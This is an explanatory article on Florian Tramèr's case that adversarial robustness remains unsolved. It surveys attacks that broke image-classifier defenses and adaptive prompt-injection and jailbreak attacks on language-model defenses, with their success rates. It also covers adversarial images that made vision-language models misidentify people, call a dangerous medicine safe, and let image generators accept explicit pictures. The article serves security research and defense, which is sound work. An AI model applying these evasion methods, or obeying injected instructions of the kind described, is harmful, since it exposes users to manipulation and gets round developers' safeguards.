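# Florian Tramèr's argument that adversarial robustness remains unsolved

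## What Tramèr claims and the terms it depends on

Adversarial machine learning is the part of computer security that studies how machine-learning models behave when someone is trying to make them fail. Early work dealt with spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that neural networks that recognized photographs very accurately would mislabel them after changes too small for a person to notice. By 2019 there were more than a thousand papers on the problem, some proposing defenses and others breaking them.

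Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, has broken many proposed defenses against adversarial attacks, and he argues with a changing group of co-authors that the effort to build such defenses has mostly failed. According to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, with Tramèr as last author), even the simplified problem the field set itself, protecting an image classifier against small, strictly bounded changes to its input, is "largely unsolved". The paper says that language models' security against the strongest possible attacks has "barely improved", though it allows that models may be getting better at resisting ordinary ones. The claim concerns attackers who know the defense and keep trying, so it is compatible with defenses that help somewhat and products that work well enough for most people on most days.

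Tramèr received his doctorate from Stanford in 2021, spent a year as visiting faculty at Google Brain and has taught at ETH Zurich since 2022. In 2024 he co-founded Invariant Labs, which builds tools for securing AI agents (programs in which a language model acts through other software). The security company Snyk bought it in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Doubts about the safety of models help sell such tools. This interest is a reason for more caution about his opinions than about his experiments, because other people can rerun an attack on a published model and check whether it works.

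### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Tramèr's lecture slides, *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), include a well-known case in which a classifier labels a photograph of a tabby cat as a tabby with 88% confidence, then as guacamole with 99% confidence after a small change to the pixels.

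The attack works much like training. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters little by little until it labels a picture of a cat as "cat". An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and gradually adjusts the picture's pixels until the classifier labels it as "guacamole".

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial examples formally. Given a classifier f and an image x whose true label is y, an adversarial example is a second image x′ such that the distance between x and x′ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. The limit on that distance is part of the threat model, security researchers' term for a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. For images, a common limit, written ε, is 8/255. Each color value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each one by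 at most 8, or about 3% of the range. Although each change is small, the attacker may change all the values at once, and even the thumbnail-sized images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 of them.

Trying changes at random would rarely work. Attackers use the gradient instead, which shows for every pixel value whether nudging it up or down will push the classifier further from the right answer. The usual method takes many small steps of this form:

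xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(xᵢ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α sets the size of the step. Proj then limits the total change to each pixel to at most ε. After a few hundred steps, the picture usually still looks like a cat to any human viewer, but an undefended classifier almost always misclassifies it. The calculation requires full access to the model's parameters. Researchers normally grant the attacker that access because a defense that depends on keeping the parameters secret fails once they leak.

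Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. When an attack fails to find an adversarial example near an image, the evaluator counts that image as safe, even if such an example exists. The measured figure is therefore only an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack can make it much too high. Some defenses inflate the figure by gradient masking, which means they make the loss so flat or so jagged that its gradient no longer leads an attack to the adversarial examples that still exist.

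Much of the argument therefore depends on how people test defenses. A static test reuses a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Tramèr and colleagues explain the weakness of static tests with a half-serious theorem: for any given attack, one can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. A defense may do well on a static test only because its designers built it to stop those known attacks. People still use static tests, and *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, describes fixed lists of attack strings as a typical way to evaluate defenses for language models.

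### Why the worst case counts

Average performance is the usual measure of a model in machine learning, and it makes sense when nobody is choosing inputs to cause trouble. Tramèr's 2019 slides give the example of a classifier that is right 99% of the time and an adversary who picks inputs from the other 1%. The classifier's accuracy against that adversary is zero, even though the adversary doesn't need to change any pixels.

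The same holds for a language model that refuses 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests. It does very well on average, but an attacker needs only one phrasing that works, can take time to find it, and can reuse or share it. Rando and colleagues add that the consequences of such rare failures become more serious as the model becomes more capable. A single success matters more if the model can help with something dangerous.

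This rests on a standard from older parts of computer security, where engineers try to build systems that cannot do certain things, no matter who asks. In a personal statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Florian Tramer* page, Tramèr treats it as an open question whether machine-learning systems can have "security boundaries" of this kind.

Two kinds of attack on language models come up throughout the debate. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or a shared document, and these make the model act against the user's intent. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, Tramèr called it "particularly scary" that a prompt injection sits in completely static data. He explained that the agent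 receives only text and has to work out for itself which parts are instructions and which are data.

### The defenses that do give some robustness

Tramèr and his co-authors accept that a few defenses against bounded changes to images rest on sound principles and provide real but partial robustness.

Adversarial training is the best-known defense. For each training image, engineers run an attack to find the most damaging change within the bound, then train the model to label the altered image correctly. Tramèr and colleagues report that a ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, keeps a robust accuracy of over 40% when trained this way and attacked at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An undefended network falls to about zero. The attacker may still succeed on more than half of the images, even though the test has only ten possible labels. A model trained only against weak attacks will not resist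 strong ones.

A certified defense mathematically guarantees that no change within a stated bound can alter the prediction for a given image. One family of methods tracks the entire range of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, and checks that the predicted label stays the same. A stronger attack can't overturn a correct certificate, so there is no risk that the defense only seems robust because it was tested against weak attacks. According to Tramèr, certified defenses in 2019 were less robust in practice than adversarial training.

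Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for large networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority determines how far anyone could alter the original without changing the outcome. The guarantee is statistical because the system can sample only a limited number of noisy copies, but the chance of error can be made very small. Rando and colleagues cite the 2019 paper on this method by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter as their example of a certified defense. Tramèr has also worked on building defenses, as joint first author of a 2023 paper on certified robustness.

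All of these protections work against the kind of change they were built for but weaken quickly against others. Tramèr and Dan Boneh, his doctoral adviser, studied attackers with two options, slightly rotating or shifting a picture and slightly changing its pixel values. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 96% with no attack to 66% when the attacker could use whichever option worked better on each picture, and to 56% when the attacker could blend the two. They also proved, for a simple statistical model of classification, that robustness to one kind of change can entail vulnerability to another, so there may be no classifier that resists both.

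Raising the bound creates a different problem. Tramèr's slides describe work on handwritten digits in which the permitted change was large enough for an attacker to alter which digit a person would read. Models trained to be extremely robust, some of them certified, still gave the original label. On these images, an undefended model agreed with people more often than the overly robust one did. A certificate could be valid for a wrong label because the bound, which was meant to cover only changes that preserve the image's meaning, also covered changes that altered it.

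This is why researchers, Tramèr included, call bounded robustness a "toy" problem. His slides credit the point to Ian Goodfellow, one of the field's founders, who described it as a simple game. A test image is drawn at random, the adversary alters it within the bound, and the defender wins by still labeling it correctly. Winning would not make a deployed system secure, but the game matters to Tramèr's argument because nobody has come close to winning it.

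### How the claim hardened

In a 2019 lecture, Tramèr was already saying that the toy problem had proved harder than expected. Part of his complaint was that researchers were over-optimizing one benchmark, and he ended by suggesting that the field might not need ten times more papers.

The 2020 study showed that new defenses still failed even after testing had improved. Earlier defenses had often failed because their designers never tried a serious attack, so one could hope that better testing would lead to better defenses. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recently published defenses, almost all of which had been through such an evaluation, and got past every one. They still call the progress in evaluation "encouraging" and expect stronger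 attacks to lead to more robust models.

A year later, Tramèr criticized his own side of the field. In the abstract of his 2021 talk *Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?*, he notes that attacks on machine-learning models did not seem to occur in practice, and argues that the attackers in academic papers were either too strong or too weak to be realistic. This limited the thesis at the time, because a classifier can be breakable for years without anyone having a reason to break it. His observation predates the spread of language-model agents, which read untrusted text and can act on it.

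New image defenses kept appearing. In November 2024 Tramèr, posting as floriantramer.bsky.social (2024), reported that one that had attracted much attention was "not robust". His co-authors upheld that verdict after one of the defense's creators found a coding error in their attack.

The position paper first appeared in February 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Rando and colleagues had renamed it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* by the time they presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in 2026. The new title is blunter than the text, in which they warn that another decade of work "may be failing" to produce meaningful progress and concede some gains in the average case.

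Tramèr's remarks from this period are closer to the text than to the title. He told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that models have become "quite a bit better" at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable". The occasion for the interview was CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that he and his collaborators had built. It splits the work between two language models instead of trusting a single agent to tell instructions from data.

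## Re-tests of defenses for image classifiers

### Thirteen defenses that had passed their own tests

Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry spent two months on the 2020 study of thirteen defenses. They wanted to know whether defenses had improved over the previous two years. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) recalls expecting the answer to be "undeniably".

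Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, which meant that independent reviewers had found them interesting and sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a different idea, so when two shared an idea or looked likely to fail in the same situations, the team kept one. They reported on every defense they had picked at the start, so their success against all of them isn't the result of leaving out failed attacks. The sample wasn't random, however, so it can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail in general.

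By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack. Even so, most of the defenses added no robustness, and their accuracy under the new attacks fell to that of a baseline model. The team sent its results to the defenses' designers before submitting the paper. Twelve groups agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth never replied.

None of this required a new technique. When a defense includes a step that blocks gradients, such as rounding pixel values, an attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step, a method published in 2018. When a defense behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The defenses' designers could have used both methods. Often they had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering what the new defense required. Tramèr and colleagues therefore call the problem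 "methodological rather than technical". Their own attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

Weak attacks also made adversarial training less effective. Several papers combined a new defense with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was more robust than either alone. Many of these combinations were less robust than plain adversarial training, because the attack used during training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples.

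Carlini attributes the poor testing partly to incentives. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Each big conference was also receiving fifty to a hundred defense papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to attack them. These pressures would produce overrated defenses even if good ones were possible, so the study is stronger evidence against the published claims than against the ideas behind them. Tramèr and colleagues accept this and say that some versions of the ideas may improve robustness.

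### Why the original attacks failed

Carlini was bothered most that the defenses had failed in a familiar way. Many of them made the gradient hard to follow, even though their designers had argued at length that they didn't.

The k-Winners-Take-All defense masks the gradient by design. A standard network passes every positive signal from one layer to the next, but this defense keeps only the k largest signals in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which signals survive, so the output can change abruptly, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output at nearby points. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can look for them without the gradient by trying many slightly different pictures and watching how the model's scores change.

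Other attacks failed because they maximized the wrong function. This function, called the loss, should rise as an attack gets closer to success, but in some of the original tests it didn't. Suppose a defense consists of a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and the attacker maximizes the sum of two scores, one for fooling each part. Even a perfect search could then fail, because the picture with the highest total might fool the classifier by a huge margin but still be rejected by the detector.

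Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in five of the thirteen defenses and consider it more fundamental than gradient masking, because a better search cannot fix it. One remedy is to adjust the cat picture until the network's internal signals resemble those produced by an ordinary photograph of something else, such as a dog. A detector that relies on those signals then has little evidence of an attack.

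### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The old faults reappeared in Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the 2024 defense by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan that Tramèr called "not robust". It makes copies of a picture at several resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each score the possible labels, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores so that no single layer dominates.

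Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, which is computationally demanding. Their model also had a property that researchers associate with real robustness. When they started from a blank image and adjusted it until the model classified it as a cat, the result had catlike features. The same process with an ordinary network usually produces something closer to static.

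In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), with Tramèr as last author, trained the defense from its published code. They first tested the designers' original attack by altering the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find adversarial examples can't establish that a model has none.

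They then improved the attack in stages, each building on the one before. They started with AutoAttack, a standard suite that many researchers run on any new defense. All the attacks in the table kept within the usual bound of 8/255.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | What the change corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| Plain gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | Too few steps to make headway against the random noise |
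| Pictures made against a copy of the model without CrossMax, then shown to the real one | 32.6% | Gradient masking by CrossMax |
| Gradient averaged over several random draws | 27.5% | A gradient that changed with every draw |
| More steps, up to 100 draws for each, and a different loss | 11.3% | Remaining weaknesses in the search and its goal |

The third change is the most informative. If CrossMax had made the model robust, pictures designed to fool a copy of the model without CrossMax should mostly have failed against the full defense. Many of them worked, which means that the adversarial examples were still there and CrossMax had only made them hard to find. The team used only 100 test pictures, so the five-point difference between 32.6% and 27.5% doesn't mean much by itself, but the fall of fifty points is large enough to be meaningful. A separate attack with a different search method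 brought the figure down to 13.8%.

The first version of this evaluation, published in November 2024, contained a serious mistake. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. The changes could therefore add up to ten times the limit, or almost a third of the full range of each color value. Because the attack could exceed the limit by so much, its success showed little about how robust the defense was within it.

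Fort found the bug and announced it in December, putting the excess at twenty times the limit (ten in the corrected report). Tramèr's account, floriantramer.bsky.social, reposted the announcement and a reply that apologized for the error and estimated the true robustness at 15% or less. The original team then repaired the attack, teamed up with a group that had been testing the defense independently, and thanked Fort in the corrected report. The figures in the table come from that report.

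So attacks need checking as much as defenses do, because people who write an attack also hope it will work and may not look hard at a result that suggests it did. But attacks are far easier to check. For the new version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defense and data. Anyone with the files can repeat the test in minutes. A defense can't be checked this way, since nobody can list all the attacks it hasn't yet been tested against.

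### A theoretical check on detectors

Some designers have tried to avoid the problem by letting the model reject suspicious pictures instead of labeling them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, presented at ICML in 2022, Tramèr (2021) proved that the advantage of this approach is smaller than it seems, even though the model only has to detect that something is wrong with a picture, not find the correct label.

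A detector is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other picture within ε of x. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The classifier runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and returns that picture's label.

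The search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. It might find some other picture x′ first. But the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is close enough to x for the detector's guarantee to cover it. Since the detector accepted x′, the label must be right. Engineers who design error-correcting codes have long known the same fact in another form: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

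This classifier would be far too slow to use in practice, because a neural network would have to search through nearby pictures, but it is useful for checking other people's claims. One published detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 2.9 (measured as straight-line distance across all pixels). If so, there would be a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes half that size, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr applied the check to fourteen published detectors, and twelve of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. None of their designers had mentioned such a breakthrough, and most had tested only against fixed attacks. One had allowed changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one into the other.

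Tramèr himself points out a gap in this argument. It makes the detectors look implausible only if unlimited computing time doesn't help much in building a robust classifier. He can't prove that, but he has some evidence that the limiting factor is data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images a model was trained on, but it falls short on new ones.

A detector can also pass the check and still be broken. The Odds Are Odd claimed about 66% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255. That claim passed because ordinary classifiers had already reached 79% at half that distance, but Tramèr and colleagues had broken the defense in 2020.

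### What has improved

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image defenses mainly by how well they withstand AutoAttack, a suite of attacks. Because AutoAttack can be badly wrong about a defense that masks its gradients, RobustBench excludes defenses with certain features known to make standard attacks fail. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, contains a copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The top model, published in 2023, had a robust accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255, compared with 59.53% for an entry from 2019. The top model also labeled 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly.

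This is real progress, about three percentage points a year, and it came largely from refining adversarial training. Among approaches that offer no guarantee, adversarial training was the only one that had survived years of attack. The leading model trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, which fits Tramèr's suspicion that data is the bottleneck. An attacker could still fool the model on almost three images in ten.

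Robust models are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the two on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The robust models were on average 29 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably choose an ordinary model.

Certified defenses have lower scores. The certified classifier that Tramèr used for comparison in his detector paper guaranteed the right label for 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector from 2021 reached 37% at 8/255, almost exactly what his theory predicts from the classifier's 39% at half that distance. Because both defenses are certified, the claims for both are certain to be true.

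In their 2023 paper on certified robustness, Tramèr, Carlini and others improved randomized smoothing by using an existing image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy of a picture before classifying it. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes with a combined size of 0.5 on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee is solid but covers only very small changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by about a third of one step out of 255.

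Tramèr's own early defense held up less well. In 2017, he and several colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples computed against other models. They intended it to stop attackers who can't see the model's parameters, and it won the first round of a defense competition that year. They later added to the paper's abstract that more elaborate attacks, also made without seeing the parameters, had reduced their models' accuracy.

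### Automating the attacks

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they tested. Five years later he helped to test whether language models could automate them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched more than 600,000 papers for image defenses and got the code from 46 of them running, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may alter each one, and has to produce altered pictures that fool the defense. It succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its level without an attack.

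In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. The version published at ICML that summer includes newer models (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the tidy ones. All the agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the tidy ones.

The defenses that survived weren't necessarily robust. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the original version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The best agent also never found the right fix when a defense's gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction. Finding such fixes was the part of the work that took skill in 2020.

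Even at this level, the results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A run against one defense cost about 50 cents to four dollars, so designers could have an agent attack their work before submitting it, and reviewers could do the same. That would ease the shortage of expert testers that Carlini described, although an agent's failure to break a defense still wouldn't prove the defense robust.

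The benchmark's published scores end with models from mid-2025, so they almost certainly understate what current models can do. In related work on language models, *Claudini* describes AI agents that started from a library of more than thirty known attack methods and devised better ones.

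## Tests of language-model defenses and deployed systems

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023), Tramèr and his co-authors found that the text attacks of the time rarely got a safety-trained chatbot to produce toxic output. But the same attacks missed harmful inputs that the team knew existed, so their failure wasn't evidence of robustness. Altered pictures easily defeated the safety training of chatbots that accept images, and the team guessed that better text attacks would do the same.

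### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Attacks had improved by October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues, with Tramèr as last author, released *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using the methods they thought most likely to beat each one. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

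The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Tramèr and others released in 2024. It simulates an assistant that handles messages, calendars and travel bookings. The attacker controls one piece of text that the assistant reads during a task, and succeeds if the assistant follows the instructions in that text. The team tested the other four defenses on different benchmarks, usually the ones their designers had used.

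| Kind of defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording repeats or marks the trusted instructions, or tells the model to resist harmful requests | 95% or more against all three |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns from examples of attacks to ignore or refuse them | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Filters | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | 90% or more against three, 71% against PIGuard |
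| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 95% against MELON; Data Sentinel failed every time |

MetaSecAlign, a version of the Llama 3.3 language model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the rate was 96% against an automated search. In this search, a language model proposes a text and revises it based on the defended assistant's response, up to 800 times. The training raised the median number of tries for a successful attack from 14 against ordinary Llama to 37, an increase that would hardly matter to an attacker.

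PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also blocked harmless inputs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the assistant completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without the filter and 39% with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filter would keep even its partial resistance if someone tuned it to block fewer harmless inputs.

The MELON defense runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the assistant still takes the same action, MELON treats the action as the result of an instruction in the data. A search that used no knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had the published description, so a persistent attacker could exploit most of the weakness without knowing the design.

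These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses because the benchmarks and definitions of success differ. In one test the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, while in another the attacker had to make the assistant carry out an unauthorized action. The results also depended heavily on the underlying model. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the others, and with PIGuard in front of it the search succeeded only 49% of the time. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger search budget would break this combination too.

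The main tests also took the defenses one at a time, whereas a careful company would combine several. In a few runs that combined two, MetaSecAlign with PIGuard in front of it still failed 64% of the time, no better than ordinary Llama with the same filter. The team left out designs such as Tramèr's own CaMeL, in which the assistant sets its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is strong evidence against defenses that rely on a model to recognize an attack, but it provides little evidence about those that limit what a fooled model can do.

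### People against programs

The team also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, typing in text, watching the assistant respond and trying again. They beat every challenge, although the organizers hadn't told them that some of the assistants had defenses.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the automated tests. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the human contestants in 100%. A scenario counted as a human success if at least one contestant broke it, so the comparison is between a crowd and a single run of a program. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the crowd's advantage therefore came from its size and variety, which real attackers on the internet also have.

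Single attempts usually failed. Contestants broke GPT-5 Mini even with a defense that repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, though only two or three submissions in a thousand worked. A company that looked only at the average attempt would overestimate this assistant's safety.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

Designers of defenses can see the public lists of attacks, and many train their models on similar ones. In most machine-learning tasks, such training would still be partly useful because future inputs resemble past ones, but an attacker can look for inputs that don't. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, and that image classifiers trained against a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way.

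Fixed lists of attacks also go out of date. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, AgentDojo's standard fixed attack had a success rate of 0%, while the search had a success rate of 75%. A designer could have added a useless defense to the model and reported a perfect score against the fixed attack.

Nasr and colleagues call the adaptive testing of language-model defenses "strictly *worse*" than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. Many designers now only reuse old attacks, and those who run an automated attack usually use a generic one without adapting it to their defense. The comparison slightly overrates the earlier testing, since adaptive tests of image defenses were also rare in 2017.

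The comparison is more convincing for attack tools. For images, a short program that follows the gradient finds adversarial examples far better than a person can. Text is harder to search because words can't change by tiny amounts, and one standard gradient method needs about 256,000 queries to choose twenty tokens (words or pieces of words). Experts who write attacks by hand regularly do better, but they are expensive and their work is hard to standardize. Even an honest designer with a small budget therefore lacks a reliable, inexpensive test.

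Counting successes is difficult because researchers often use another model to decide whether an attack worked, and an automated attacker can learn to produce attacks that this model wrongly marks as successful. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

### Later tests by other groups

Other researchers have since also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gap is usually smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is much lower than the 2025 figures, but the later tests used smaller models and a different attacker. Because an adaptive attack's success depends on the skill of its designer, the lower figure doesn't show that the defenses are better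 than Nasr and colleagues found.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended setups over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can work well when the secret is specified in advance, but many harmful actions have no fixed form to check for.

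Some designers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a training method against prompt injection and limits its claims to fixed attacks. The paper also tests an adaptive attack, but in most cases the attack never had a first success to build on. The paper does not present this as a good result, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

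In the most recent study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models give way to fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a large public contest. This is an improvement, but replaying attacks written for one model on another tests only resistance to fixed attacks. The only adaptive attacker with public code also did poorly, even against older models.

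Kurakin and colleagues therefore built a stronger attacker, a team of AI agents that share notes as they search. They tested it on 100 simulated tasks in which the injected instruction asked for something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. A model could then resist only by ignoring instructions in the data, not by recognizing that an action was dangerous. Every model resisted less as the attacker became more capable, and even the most robust models sometimes followed the injected instruction when facing the strongest version.

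The danger to Gemini users may be smaller than in the test, because the harmless goals probably made the attacker's job easier and the testers had turned off the protections that normally surround Gemini. Three of the researchers had worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so this isn't an entirely independent confirmation.

### Attacks on what a model sees

In May 2026, Tramèr and three colleagues returned to images in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026). They attacked six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Newer models, including Gemini 4, have come out since.

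The team deliberately used old techniques. If the simplest known attack works, a skilled attacker can presumably do better. The team couldn't see the commercial models' parameters, so they altered pictures to fool publicly available image models, relying on a finding from the 2010s that a picture that fools one model often fools others. For most pictures, they kept the change to each pixel value within the usual limit of 8/255.

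The paper's seven case studies covered false claims about historical events, dangerous advice, misidentified people, three kinds of content filter, and shopping recommendations. Its headline range of 22% to 100% comes from the larger tests of identification and filters.

| Test | Systems | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model names the person the attacker chose | Grok, Qwen, Llama, Gemini | 22% to 54% |
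| The model fails to name the person actually shown | The same four | 84% to 96% |
| An image generator accepts explicit pictures that it had refused | Three image generators, from OpenAI, Google and xAI | 70% to 100% |
| An image generator accepts pictures of public figures that it had refused | Google's generator | 86% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude are missing from the first two tests because they declined to identify people. The gap between the first two rows shows that hiding someone's identity is much easier than making a model mistake them for a specific other person.

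The results on historical events are harder to interpret because the photographs really had been altered. The team modified eight famous photographs so that models would associate them with fake news. The share the models called fake ranged from 37.5% (Claude) to 100% (a Gemini image model). In a separate test, models that compared an original with its altered copy could identify the altered one by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore have been correct about the file, even if a user would take them as statements about history.

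The attack also needed changes four times the usual size on pictures of packaging, because models read printed text well. With changes that large, five of the six models repeatedly said that a medicine known to cause birth defects was safe in pregnancy. Users could notice the attack, since the changes are often faintly visible and a model giving a long explanation may mention an object that isn't in the picture.

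The attacks almost never made a model name the chosen person at 4/255, half the usual bound. This seems to be because the attacker lacked access to the model's parameters. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that changes of 4/255 or less can redirect vision-language models when the attacker has their parameters. Its experiments didn't test whether such small changes also fool other models.

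Newer models are still vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) used a different attack and gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described altered pictures as if they showed the attacker's chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues reported their own findings to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply.

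### Why alignment training doesn't help

In this attack, the altered picture looks to the model like a harmless medicine, so the model does what its developers want and honestly says that the medicine is safe. Better training might help against jailbreaks and prompt injections, where the model does something that its training should have prevented. But training the model to be more honest would not change its answer here, and training it to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help if it sees nothing dangerous. The attack even depends on the model's usual honesty, because users wouldn't trust a model known for lying. Web search may not correct the mistake either, since some of the altered pictures also misled Google's reverse image search.

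This also limits the attacker, who can only get the answer an honest model would give about a different picture. A model with access to the news won't announce a celebrity's death because of an altered photograph. To spread such a rumor, the attacker has to write the question and the surrounding text so that a truthful answer about the wrong picture misleads the reader.

### Do adversarial examples matter in practice?

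For years, critics questioned whether adversarial examples mattered in practice. A person could see that an image the model labeled guacamole showed a cat, and an attacker could defeat a real system with a sticker or an odd camera angle instead of carefully hidden changes. Zhang and colleagues, who include a 2021 talk by Tramèr among these criticisms, respond that people now ask models to check photographs, compare products and judge what is safe. The user and the model look at the same file, and the user has no reason to suspect that the model sees something different. It therefore matters in this setting that the change is hard to notice, whereas in many earlier scenarios it didn't.

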